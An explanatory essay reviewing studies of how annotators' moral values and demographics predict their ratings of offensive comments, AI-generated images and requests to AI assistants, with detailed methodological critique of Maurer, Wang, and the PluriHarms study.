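A dataset with over 100,000 ratings can contain much less evidence about people than its size suggests. Someone who gives one comment a high rating will tend to give the next one a high rating too, so 32 ratings from one woman tell us much less about the effect of care than single ratings from 32 women. A standard approximation for the effective number of ratings is

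$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of ratings, *m* is the number per person and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between people. Maurer and colleagues kept 139,379 ratings from the 21-country dataset, or about 32 per person. If ρ were 0.3 (an invented figure), these would be worth about 13,400 independent ratings for studying a trait such as care.

Maurer and colleagues allowed for this by giving every annotator and every comment its own baseline. They also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero, and counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. To see which results would hold up with new annotators, they randomly split the 4,309 people into two halves and analysed each half separately.

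Care was the only annotator characteristic that predicted offensiveness ratings on its own in both halves of the data. Age, gender, country, perceived socio-economic status and the other five moral foundations did not. This is probably the best evidence that a moral questionnaire can predict these ratings when demographics do not.

The comparison puts country at somewhat of a disadvantage, though. Every annotator in a half has a care score, so the model can use more than 2,000 people to estimate one coefficient. Country requires 20 coefficients, one for each country the model compares with the United States, and each country has only about 100 people in each half. An equally important effect would be much harder to detect when split across 20 coefficients.

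The loss of purity as a predictor also contradicts the 2023 result less than it seems to. People who score high on one foundation tend to score high on several, so a method that discards uncertain effects may keep only one of two overlapping predictors. The new analysis also includes country, so some of the variation between regions that purity explained may now count as a difference between countries.

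Many of the surviving effects were combinations, and roughly 40% linked a characteristic of the annotator to particular kinds of words in the comment. For instance, women seemed to rate comments with slurs about prostitution higher, although gender by itself made no reliable difference. Equality scores and socio-economic status each had a different effect among Chinese annotators. However, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the annotators. A link between being Egyptian and reacting to abusive words appeared in the first half but not the second, even though both rated the same comments and had similar backgrounds.

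Maurer and colleagues also analysed three other datasets of harmful language, none of which includes moral foundations scores. In two of them, no annotator characteristic survived by itself. One of the two has only 262 annotators, so its 13,036 ratings would be equivalent to about 830 independent ones under the same assumption about ρ. Earlier researchers had reported demographic differences in that dataset, and Maurer and colleagues suggest these may have disappeared because the new model gives each annotator a separate baseline.

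In the remaining dataset, two characteristics predicted ratings in all three subsets tested: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers predict the rating well because they are almost the same judgment as the rating. They would help a platform decide what to show somebody, but they don't reveal the values behind the decision.

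### Moral language in comments on images

Researchers can also look for moral foundations in what annotators write. Wang and colleagues had 637 people each rate about 50 AI-generated images. The images came from a set of 1,000 prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. People rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, and they could add a comment.

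GPT-4o then labelled the 5,372 comments for the six foundations and found moral language in 24.4% of them. Harm ratings were 0.79 higher for comments that expressed care, 0.76 higher for those that expressed equality, and 0.85 higher for those that expressed purity. These must be points on the rating scale, since standardised coefficients that large could hardly all be true at once. The differences are large, given that average ratings of harm to others were only a little above 1.

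Annotators also agreed slightly less on comments about care or purity. The coefficient was 0.04 for each, on an agreement measure that averaged about 0.6. The published coefficients are positive, but Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a decrease. The other four foundations had no significant association with agreement.

These coefficients are much larger than any from the questionnaires, but they are weaker evidence that annotators' values shape their ratings. An annotator who rates an image 4 and wants to explain why will naturally mention the injured child or the nudity, so her comment restates the reason for her rating or supplies one afterwards. Someone who rates an image 0 has nothing to explain and may write only that it is a nice picture. The correlation would appear even if both annotators had identical values and had seen different images.

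The comments also depend heavily on what the images show. The prompt words most closely associated with comments about purity included "nudity", "naked" and "sexual", while "toddler", "baby" and "knife" were associated with comments about care. A mention of purity therefore partly reflects the content of the prompt or image rather than the annotator's values. A purity score from a questionnaire doesn't have this problem, because it is the same whichever image the person sees next.

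Annotators wrote comments for only 16.8% of their ratings. A third never wrote any, while 90 commented on more than 20 images each, so the results may mostly describe people who like to explain their ratings.

GPT-4o's labels add another source of error. Wang and colleagues tested them on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained annotators had already labelled.

| Foundation | Share of GPT-4o's labels that were correct | Share of actual cases it found |
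|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Equality | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 0.31 | 0.20 |

For purity, this means GPT-4o found about 91 of the 456 relevant posts and wrongly labelled about 200 others. These mistakes could bias the coefficient in either direction. Random mistakes would usually weaken it, in which case the real association between purity and harm is stronger than the estimate. But if GPT-4o tends to detect purity whenever a comment sounds disgusted, and disgusted people give high harm ratings, its mistakes would strengthen the coefficient.

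The study also includes an example that supports keeping demographic information. For one prompt containing a racial slur against Black people, all the Black annotators labelled the resulting image safe and all the others labelled it unsafe. A single example can't establish a pattern, but annotators' scores for care or purity would not obviously have predicted this split.

### Offence and harm

An annotator can find a comment very offensive without thinking that it hurts anyone, as with the obscene song for a grandfather's grave. Annotators can also think a request is harmful without finding it offensive. Nadia and Irene think the parent's request to read a daughter's messages is quite harmful, but all three raters might give it the lowest score for offensiveness because it contains no rude words.

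Care also plays a simpler part in judgments of offensive comments than in judgments of the parent's request. An insult has a target, so people who care more about protecting others are likely to find it worse. Care can count for or against the parent's request (this is an illustrative reading, not the output of a real system). The effect of care found in the 21-country data could therefore disappear for requests of this kind, even if the original result is correct.

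Giving half of the annotators a definition of offensive language helps to deal with differences in how strong the word "offensive" is across languages and cultures. If people in two countries rated the comments differently only for this reason, a common definition should bring their ratings closer together, but they would still be rating offence rather than harm.

Even a direct question about harm leaves the annotator to decide whose harm to consider. In the image study, women's ratings averaged 0.98 for harm to themselves and 1.21 for harm to others, while men's averaged 0.77 and 1.13. This suggests that men and women differ more when rating harm to themselves. A value score could likewise predict one of these ratings but not the other. Li and colleagues' study is closer to what AI companies need, because the same people rated the harmfulness of AI prompts and completed both Schwartz and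 moral foundations questionnaires.

### Which comes first

None of these studies changed anyone's values, so a correlation between care and ratings could have several explanations. People who care about protecting others may notice more harm. Being abused online may make someone value care more and see comments as abusive more readily. And if people answer the questionnaire just after reading thirty insults, the insults could raise their care scores.

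Mediation analysis can't establish that region shapes values, which then shape ratings, because the same correlations would fit a different order. Growing up in a region could make people more sensitive to offensive speech, and that sensitivity could lead them to agree more strongly with statements about care. Measuring values some weeks before the ratings would rule out the possibility that the thirty insults affected annotators' answers about values, but not that earlier abuse did. An experiment could go further by reminding a random half of the annotators of their values and checking whether their ratings change.

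### People who agree with everything

The way annotators use rating scales could also explain why their moral foundations scores predict their ratings of harm and offence. Agreeing with a statement on the MFQ-2 always raises the score, and a higher number on a harm or offensiveness scale always means more harm or offence, so people who tend to choose high numbers will score high on both.

Even a modest habit can produce a misleading correlation. If it accounts for 20% of the variance in care scores and 10% of the variance in people's average ratings, the two will correlate at √(0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.14, even if they are otherwise unrelated. In a sample of 4,309 people, that correlation would be highly significant.

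Two invented annotators show what the problem looks like.

| | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Average of the other five foundations | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Rating of an insult | 5 | 4 |
| Rating of a harmless comment | 2 | 1 |

Amira has the higher care score and finds the insult more offensive, as the theory predicts. But both people score only 0.1 higher on care than on the other foundations, and both rate the insult 3 points above the harmless comment. If a researcher subtracts each person's usual level from their scores and ratings, the two people no longer differ.

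As with the country averages, subtraction may also remove something real, since Amira may truly find most comments more offensive than Ben does.

The analysis by Maurer and colleagues gives each annotator a separate baseline, so one person's 32 ratings don't count as 32 independent pieces of evidence. This doesn't rule out a habit of choosing high numbers as the explanation for the effect of care. That effect still comes from comparing people with high and low baselines, and the habit would raise both the baseline and the care score. Including all six foundations in the same model helps more, because a habit of agreeing should raise all six scores, whereas only care predicted ratings reliably in both halves.

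One of Davani and colleagues' moral groups consists of people who agreed with every foundation. A researcher can also leave this group out and check whether care still predicts everyone else's ratings. This would be a useful precaution in countries such as Egypt, where average scores were high on almost every foundation.

Wang and colleagues asked about harm to oneself and harm to others, which allows a similar comparison within each person. If a man adds half a point to every answer, subtracting his rating of harm to himself from his rating of harm to others cancels the half point. The gap between the two ratings was 0.36 for men and 0.22 for women, so a constant habit of rating high or low can't explain why the gap was larger for men. The same subtraction would work for comparing people with high and low care scores.

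The most convincing results are those in which a value raises some ratings and lowers others, because a general tendency to rate high or low could not produce both effects. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservative annotators gave lower ratings to anti-Black statements and higher ratings to posts in African American English.

Answer style can also hide a real connection. *Beyond Consensus* cites evidence that agreeable and conscientious people are more lenient evaluators. If agreeable annotators readily endorse statements about caring for others but are reluctant to call comments offensive, their high care scores will accompany low ratings, even if care makes other people stricter. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure personality and moral foundations in the same annotators. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) describes a hate-speech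 dataset whose annotators completed both the MFQ-2 and a personality questionnaire, but leaves the effect on their labels to future work.

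## Text features and annotator features tested together: the PluriHarms study

PluriHarms, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, describes both its texts and its annotators in detail, whereas datasets of harmful language usually describe only one or the other. It contains 150 requests to an AI assistant, each labeled with the harms and values it involves. The same 100 people rated every request and answered questionnaires on Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. A dataset like this should show whether people who value security highly also give it more weight when they judge a request.

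### Choosing 150 requests

Li and colleagues took 5,692 requests from AIR-Bench, an existing safety benchmark, and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 variants of each, at harm levels from 0.0 (benign) to 1.0 (unambiguously harmful). In one published series, the request at level 0.0 is about the legal steps for buying a gun, the one at 0.5 is about whether private gun sales are really untraceable, and the one at 1.0 is for a guide to smuggling and selling guns. An invented series on the parent's request might run from how to talk to a teenager about strangers online to how to blackmail her with her own messages, with reading the messages in secret somewhere in the middle.

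This produced 62,612 requests. SafetyAnalyst, which several of the same researchers had built, scored them for 16 kinds of harmful action and seven kinds of harmful effect. Kaleido listed the values, rights and duties involved, and clustering software grouped these into 39 categories, which GPT-4o named. Some categories, like "Animal Welfare and Humane Treatment", are quite specific. Others overlap, such as "Justice and Fairness", "Fairness and Honesty Duties", "Fairness and Equal Treatment Rights" and "Equality". A single concern about fairness can therefore enter the analysis several times, as it could in Kaleido's own lists.

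The category "Right to Privacy and Protection" combines two concerns that conflict in the parent's request. It could apply because the daughter wants to be left alone or because she may be in danger. (This label is illustrative, not the output of a real system.) Nadia and Tom disagree about which concern matters more, and a single score for both can't represent their disagreement.

Li and colleagues wanted requests that people would disagree about. To pick 150, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate sets and keeps those closest to a target mix. The target had 64% of the requests at levels 0.4 to 0.6, 1% at each end of the scale, and an even spread of actions, effects and values. This choice affects all the later results. Text features would have looked more powerful with more clear cases, since it takes very little information to tell a question about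 the weather from one about child trafficking.

### A hundred raters and three factors

The raters were 100 people in the United States, recruited online, not counting eight who failed attention checks. They first answered 60 questions, took a two-minute break, and then rated all 150 requests in random order from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. Because the questionnaires came first, the requests can't have influenced the raters' value scores, though the questions about values may have influenced the ratings.

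The ratings suggest that people took the task seriously. On six extra requests chosen as clear cases, they rated the harmful ones 92 on average and the benign ones 7. Across the 150 main requests, DeepSeek's harm levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings. People disagreed most about requests at levels 0.4 to 0.8.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. They describe a request about covertly favouring applicants from prestigious universities, for which ratings averaged 51 but ranged from 0 to 100. They also count 275 "unsure" answers, which leaves 14,725 ratings.

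The questionnaires were the ten-item Schwartz survey, the 20-item short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and scales for empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. They gave each person 21 scores, including ten centred Schwartz values and five foundations. Many of these scores were highly correlated, so Li and colleagues used factor analysis to reduce them to three.

| Factor | High scores go with | Low scores go with |
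|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power and authority | Universalism and benevolence |
| 2 | Concern about harm and fairness, empathy, imagination, AI literacy | Less of each |
| 3 | Tradition, authority and purity | Hedonism and stimulation |

Factors 1 and 3 look a little like the two axes of Schwartz's circle. Factor 2 is harder to interpret, because annotators could score high on it either if they are very distressed by other people's suffering or if they read a lot of novels and know how chatbots work. Li and colleagues call the factors "weakly interpretable".

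### What the text explains

Li and colleagues first predicted the ratings from text features alone, giving each annotator a separate baseline. The lasso, a form of regression that drops less useful features, kept 42, of which 36 were statistically significant. Together, these features explained 27.3% of the variance.

The features that raised ratings most included harm to children, self-harm, criminal activities, and duties related to fairness and fundamental rights. Psychological harm, social harm, and cultural diversity and inclusion had negative coefficients.

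Li and colleagues count 64 text features, but those they list add up to 63: 16 actions, seven effects, 39 value categories and the harm level. The harm level differs from the rest because it records how harmful the request DeepSeek generated was meant to be, so it is almost a rating itself. An analysis of how much values and consequences explain should leave it out.

### How psychological harm can lower a rating

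Li and colleagues conclude that people weigh immediate, tangible risks more heavily than abstract, institutional or psychological ones. This may be true, but a negative coefficient implies more than a lower weight. Taken literally, it means that a request seems less harmful the more psychological harm it involves, which hardly anyone believes.

Overlap between features is a more likely explanation. A regression coefficient compares requests that score the same on every other feature. Suppose two requests have the same score for harm to children, and one asks how to open a medicine cabinet while the other asks how to tease a shy classmate. The second will score higher for psychological harm, but most people will rate it less harmful because nobody is likely to die. The regression's physical harm score should account for this difference, but the scores come from SafetyAnalyst, whose predicted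 effects people found plausible only about half the time. If the physical harm score is inaccurate, a high psychological harm score will still indicate a milder kind of danger.

The same thing can happen even when psychological harm goes with higher ratings overall. With two standardised features, the coefficient for psychological harm is

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_1 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of child harm and psychological harm with the ratings, and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Let these be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 (invented figures). The coefficient is then (0.2 − 0.3)/0.64, or −0.16, although the simple correlation is positive.

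Li and colleagues limited overlap by requiring every feature to have a variance inflation factor below 5, but this still allows the other features to explain up to 80% of a feature's variance. In the example the factor is only 1.56, so their rule wouldn't have prevented the change of sign. It would help to report each feature's simple correlation with the ratings beside its coefficient.

### Readable labels against a model's activations

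To find out how much their labels missed, Li and colleagues repeated the regression with the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, in this case 4,096 for each request. Principal component analysis condenses them into fewer numbers, called components.

| Text features used | Number kept | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and value labels | 42 | 0.273 |
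| Components, matched in number | 42 | 0.339 |
| Components, chosen from the first 119 | 70 | 0.391 |

(Li and colleagues write that the components predict "mean" ratings, but they compare the results directly with 0.273, so they presumably used individual ratings in all three cases.)

The labels explained 81% as much as the same number of components. That is encouraging because people can understand a label such as "child harm", unlike a component. But the comparison doesn't show that raters think in terms of values, rights and duties, since a plain list of topics, such as guns, sex and money, might have explained as much.

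All three figures are probably higher than they would be for new requests. By chance alone, 42 features unrelated to harm would explain, on average, 42/149, or 28%, of the variance in 150 requests' average ratings. Differences between those averages must make up at least 0.391 of the total variance, since text features alone explained that much, so 42 unrelated features would be expected to reach an *R*² of about 0.11. The real labels reached 0.273, but some of that is likely due to chance.

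The same problem affects the claim that 0.391 is a practical upper bound. With 149 unrelated features, a regression could reproduce the average rating of every request exactly. Only a test on requests left out of the fitting could show how well these features can predict the ratings.

### What the raters' traits explain

Li and colleagues then predicted ratings from ten demographic answers and the three psychological factors, giving each request a separate baseline. These 13 features explained 2.32% of the variance. People gave higher ratings if they had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often. More educated people, men and liberals gave lower ratings. The result for liberals does not necessarily conflict with American liberals' tendency to score higher on care than conservatives, because the regression also includes Factor 2, which covers part of what the care score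 measures.

Li and colleagues say that ten of the 13 features were significant, but they also name four demographic features that were not, which would leave at most nine.

PluriHarms defends the small *R*² by arguing that most of the variation lies between requests rather than annotators, which limits what annotator features can explain. It also points out that traits improve the model's fit as measured by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra coefficients.

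The first argument is right in principle. But Li and colleagues chose borderline requests because people disagree about them, so differences between annotators should account for more of the variance than in an ordinary safety dataset. They also don't report how much of the variance lies between annotators. The traits would explain almost half of that share if it were 5%, but less than a tenth if it were 30%.

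*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analyses eight safety datasets with models that give each rater and each item its own baseline. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained differences between raters by about 5% on average, and so did adding the cultural zone that a rater's country belongs to. Demographics therefore seem to explain only a small part of the differences between raters, even when the differences between texts are set aside. PluriHarms can't be used to compare cultural zones because all its raters live in the United States.

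The second argument is weaker. Without a baseline for each annotator, the regression treats ratings from the same person as independent. This makes chance differences between 100 people look significant, and the information criterion doesn't correct for it. On average, 13 traits unrelated to the ratings would explain 13/99, or 13%, of the variance in 100 annotators' average ratings. If differences between those averages made up 18% of the total variance (an invented share), the unrelated traits would reach an *R*² of 0.024, slightly more than the real traits did.

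This concern is greater for the model in which Li and colleagues let the traits interact with each other, which raised the explained variance to 0.0686. Education, for example, strengthened the effect of Factor 2, and political differences were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity. But 13 traits form 78 pairs, which makes 91 possible predictors for 100 people. With that many, a regression can find combinations that fit only these annotators. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators in the 21-country data into two groups of more than 2,000 people each, only about half of the effects found in one group also appeared in the other.

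### Where the text and the rater meet

Schwartz's theory predicts that a value affects a judgment when it is both relevant to the act and important to the person. To test for such interactions, Li and colleagues fitted a model with text features, annotator features and combinations of the two. They report an *R*² of 0.300 in one place and 0.307 in another. Twenty-one combinations were significant, including these:

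| Annotator feature | Text feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 (power and authority) | Sexual content | 0.036 |
| Straight | Child harm | 0.034 |
| White | Child harm | 0.034 |
| Factor 1 (power and authority) | Child harm | −0.033 |
| More liberal | Child harm | 0.032 |
| Older | Psychological harm | −0.026 |
| Factor 1 (power and authority) | Justice and fairness | −0.021 |
| Religion more important | Sexual content | 0.020 |
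| Factor 2 (prosocial and open) | Harm to liberty | −0.018 |

A positive coefficient means that the text feature raises the ratings of people with that trait more than it raises other people's. All the features and ratings are measured in standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), the first coefficient adds about one point when both the annotator's Factor 1 score and the request's sexual content are one standard deviation above average, and about four points when both are two standard deviations above average.

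Text features alone explained 0.273 of the variance, and annotator features alone explained 0.023. Because every annotator rated every request, the two sets of features are practically uncorrelated, and their shares can be added to give 0.296. The interactions between text features and annotator features therefore account for only about 0.004 to 0.011.

Around 70% of the variance remains unexplained, so this doesn't mean that people mostly agree. Much of the unexplained variance may come from people reacting differently to particular requests, either because of things that nobody measured or in ways that three factors and 63 labels are too crude to capture. Some of the rest will be carelessness and changes of mind. The study can't separate these possibilities because nobody rated the same request twice.

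### What this says about the theories

None of the regressions tested a Schwartz value or moral foundation on its own. A weak effect of Factor 3 could hide a strong effect of purity if tradition had no effect or the opposite one. The effect of Factor 1 on sexual content could come from valuing power, respecting authority, or caring little about universalism, and the coefficient would be the same in each case. So the small share due to annotators doesn't show that Schwartz values or moral foundations are poor predictors of harm ratings, but it gives little reason to think they are good ones.

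Two of the interaction results are still mildly surprising for moral foundations theory. People who care about purity should react most strongly to sexual content, but the significant interactions don't include one between sexual content and the factor that contains purity. They do include one between sexual content and religion, which may account for part of purity's effect. Concern about harm belongs to Factor 2, yet people who scored high on that factor didn't give significantly more weight to harm to children. Perhaps nearly everyone gives it so much weight that there is little room to differ.

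The results don't favor either dyadic morality or moral foundations theory. The strong effect of harm to children fits the dyadic idea that people look for a vulnerable victim, but moral foundations theorists would also expect it, because the care foundation supposedly evolved to protect children. Li and colleagues asked only how harmful each request was, and to compare the two theories they would also have needed to ask how wrong it was.

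A better test would use the separate scores. Each person rated 150 requests, which is enough to estimate roughly how much weight they give to sexual content. Researchers could then check whether people with higher purity scores give it more weight. Oesterling and colleagues estimate such individual weights by modeling each annotator separately from features of the texts, without using demographics. But according to Shi and colleagues, the released PluriHarms data contain only the three factor scores, so outside researchers can't compare the weights with purity scores.

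### Predicting one person's ratings

In the final part of the study, Li and colleagues tried to predict how each person would rate 50 requests, using that person's ratings of the other 100 to fit or instruct the systems. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, on a scale where 0.01 is one point out of 100. Shi and colleagues calculated the figure for the best possible shared score, which shows how well a system could do if it had to give everyone the same score but knew the best score for each request.

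| System | What it knows about the person | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 0.386 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to average ratings | Nothing | 0.361 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to the person | Weights estimated from 100 ratings | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | Nothing | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, shown average ratings | Nothing | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, shown a value profile | A written summary of the person's values | 0.233 |
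| Best possible shared score | Nothing | 0.206 |
| GPT-4.1, shown the person's ratings | 100 ratings | 0.196 |

An error of 0.196 is still almost 20 points, but it is slightly below the lowest error possible from predicting one score per request for everyone, so GPT-4.1 must have captured some differences between individual annotators. Average ratings hardly improved its predictions.

SafetyAnalyst improved by 0.050 when Li and colleagues fitted its weights to each person, but it still did worse than GPT-4.1 did without any information about the person. Personal weights can't help much if the tree of consequences leaves out what the person was worried about. Irene's rating of the parent's request, for example, depends almost entirely on the possibility of a stalker. If the tree left that out, no set of weights would let the system predict her rating. (This tree is illustrative, not SafetyAnalyst's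 output.)

### What a written profile leaves out

The value profile was a list of general values and beliefs that GPT-4.1 wrote after reading a person's 100 ratings. The profile reduced the error from 0.263 to 0.233, while the ratings themselves reduced it to 0.196. The profile therefore achieved 45% of the improvement possible with the ratings (0.030 of 0.067).

Li and colleagues suggest that written profiles don't fully capture what drives people's judgments. This is a reasonable reading, but the profiles also lose information unrelated to values, such as how a person uses the rating scale. Suppose Tom and his brother hold the same values, but Tom never rates anything above 60 while his brother uses the whole scale. A list of their general values would leave out this difference, which would be obvious from a hundred ratings by each.

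Adding each person's average rating and range to the profile would show how much of the gap comes from how people use the scale. Always predicting a person's own median rating would also give a useful baseline. If that baseline came close to 0.196, GPT-4.1's result would reflect people's rating habits more than their views of what is harmful.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* gives a more favourable result, with profiles preserving more than 70% of the useful information in people's ratings. The researchers trained a language model to predict ratings, then measured its loss on new ones. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the answer the person actually gave. The share of information preserved is

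$$\frac{\text{loss without information} - \text{loss with the profile}}{\text{loss without information} - \text{loss with the person's ratings}}$$

If the three losses were 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, for example, the profile would preserve 0.15/0.20, or 75%.

This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 45% from PluriHarms. The two are based on different measures of error, and people in the earlier datasets chose between a few options, so personal habits could affect their answers less than on a scale from 0 to 100. The earlier study also trained its model to use profiles, so the model could learn how people described as "protective of children" tend to rate things. Li and colleagues only gave GPT-4.1 instructions, so it had to guess how such people would rate them.

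The figure of 70% held in all four large datasets. In one of these, ValuePrism, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a rater, rather than each person. Profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did in every dataset with demographic information except a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology were very informative. Using profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions.

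A profile can also predict ratings well without describing values in Schwartz's sense. When the researchers sorted people who had rated chatbot conversations for toxicity into two groups, group membership alone preserved 60% of the useful information. One group's description included "High tolerance for offensive language", and the other's included "Sensitivity to potential harm". These phrases mostly restate how people rated the conversations, without showing whether the tolerant group values free expression, grew up with rough jokes or doesn't care much about chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings and that the profile writer may pick one arbitrarily.

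Neither study tried the more direct approach of giving a language model the person's questionnaire answers, although Li and colleagues had these for all 100 people. If a profile based on the answers had predicted the ratings as well as a profile based on past ratings did, this would have been good evidence that the questionnaires measure something relevant to harm judgments.

### Newer models, same people

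Shi and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in September 2026. Given a person's past ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of 0.188, GPT-5.4 had 0.176 and Kimi-K3 had 0.168. All three errors were lower than GPT-4.1's 0.196, so better models can evidently learn more from the same 100 ratings.

They also trained a much smaller model, SubJudge, which receives the request and the person's ten demographic answers but none of the psychological scores. Its training labels came from other language models, which compared pairs of requests and people and predicted which would get the higher rating. SubJudge's error was 0.166, compared with 0.164 for a version trained on the annotators' own ratings.

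This is surprising, because the same ten demographic answers and the three factors explained only 0.0232 of the variance in the original regression. The version trained on human ratings may have done well because the same 100 people appear in both the training and the test data, and ten answers about age, income, religion and so on may be enough to identify each of them. The model could then have learned that one particular 52-year-old with a doctorate gives low ratings, without learning anything about people like him. It is harder to explain why training on labels from other language models worked almost as well. Testing both versions on people who were not in the training data would show whether demographics predict harm ratings that well.
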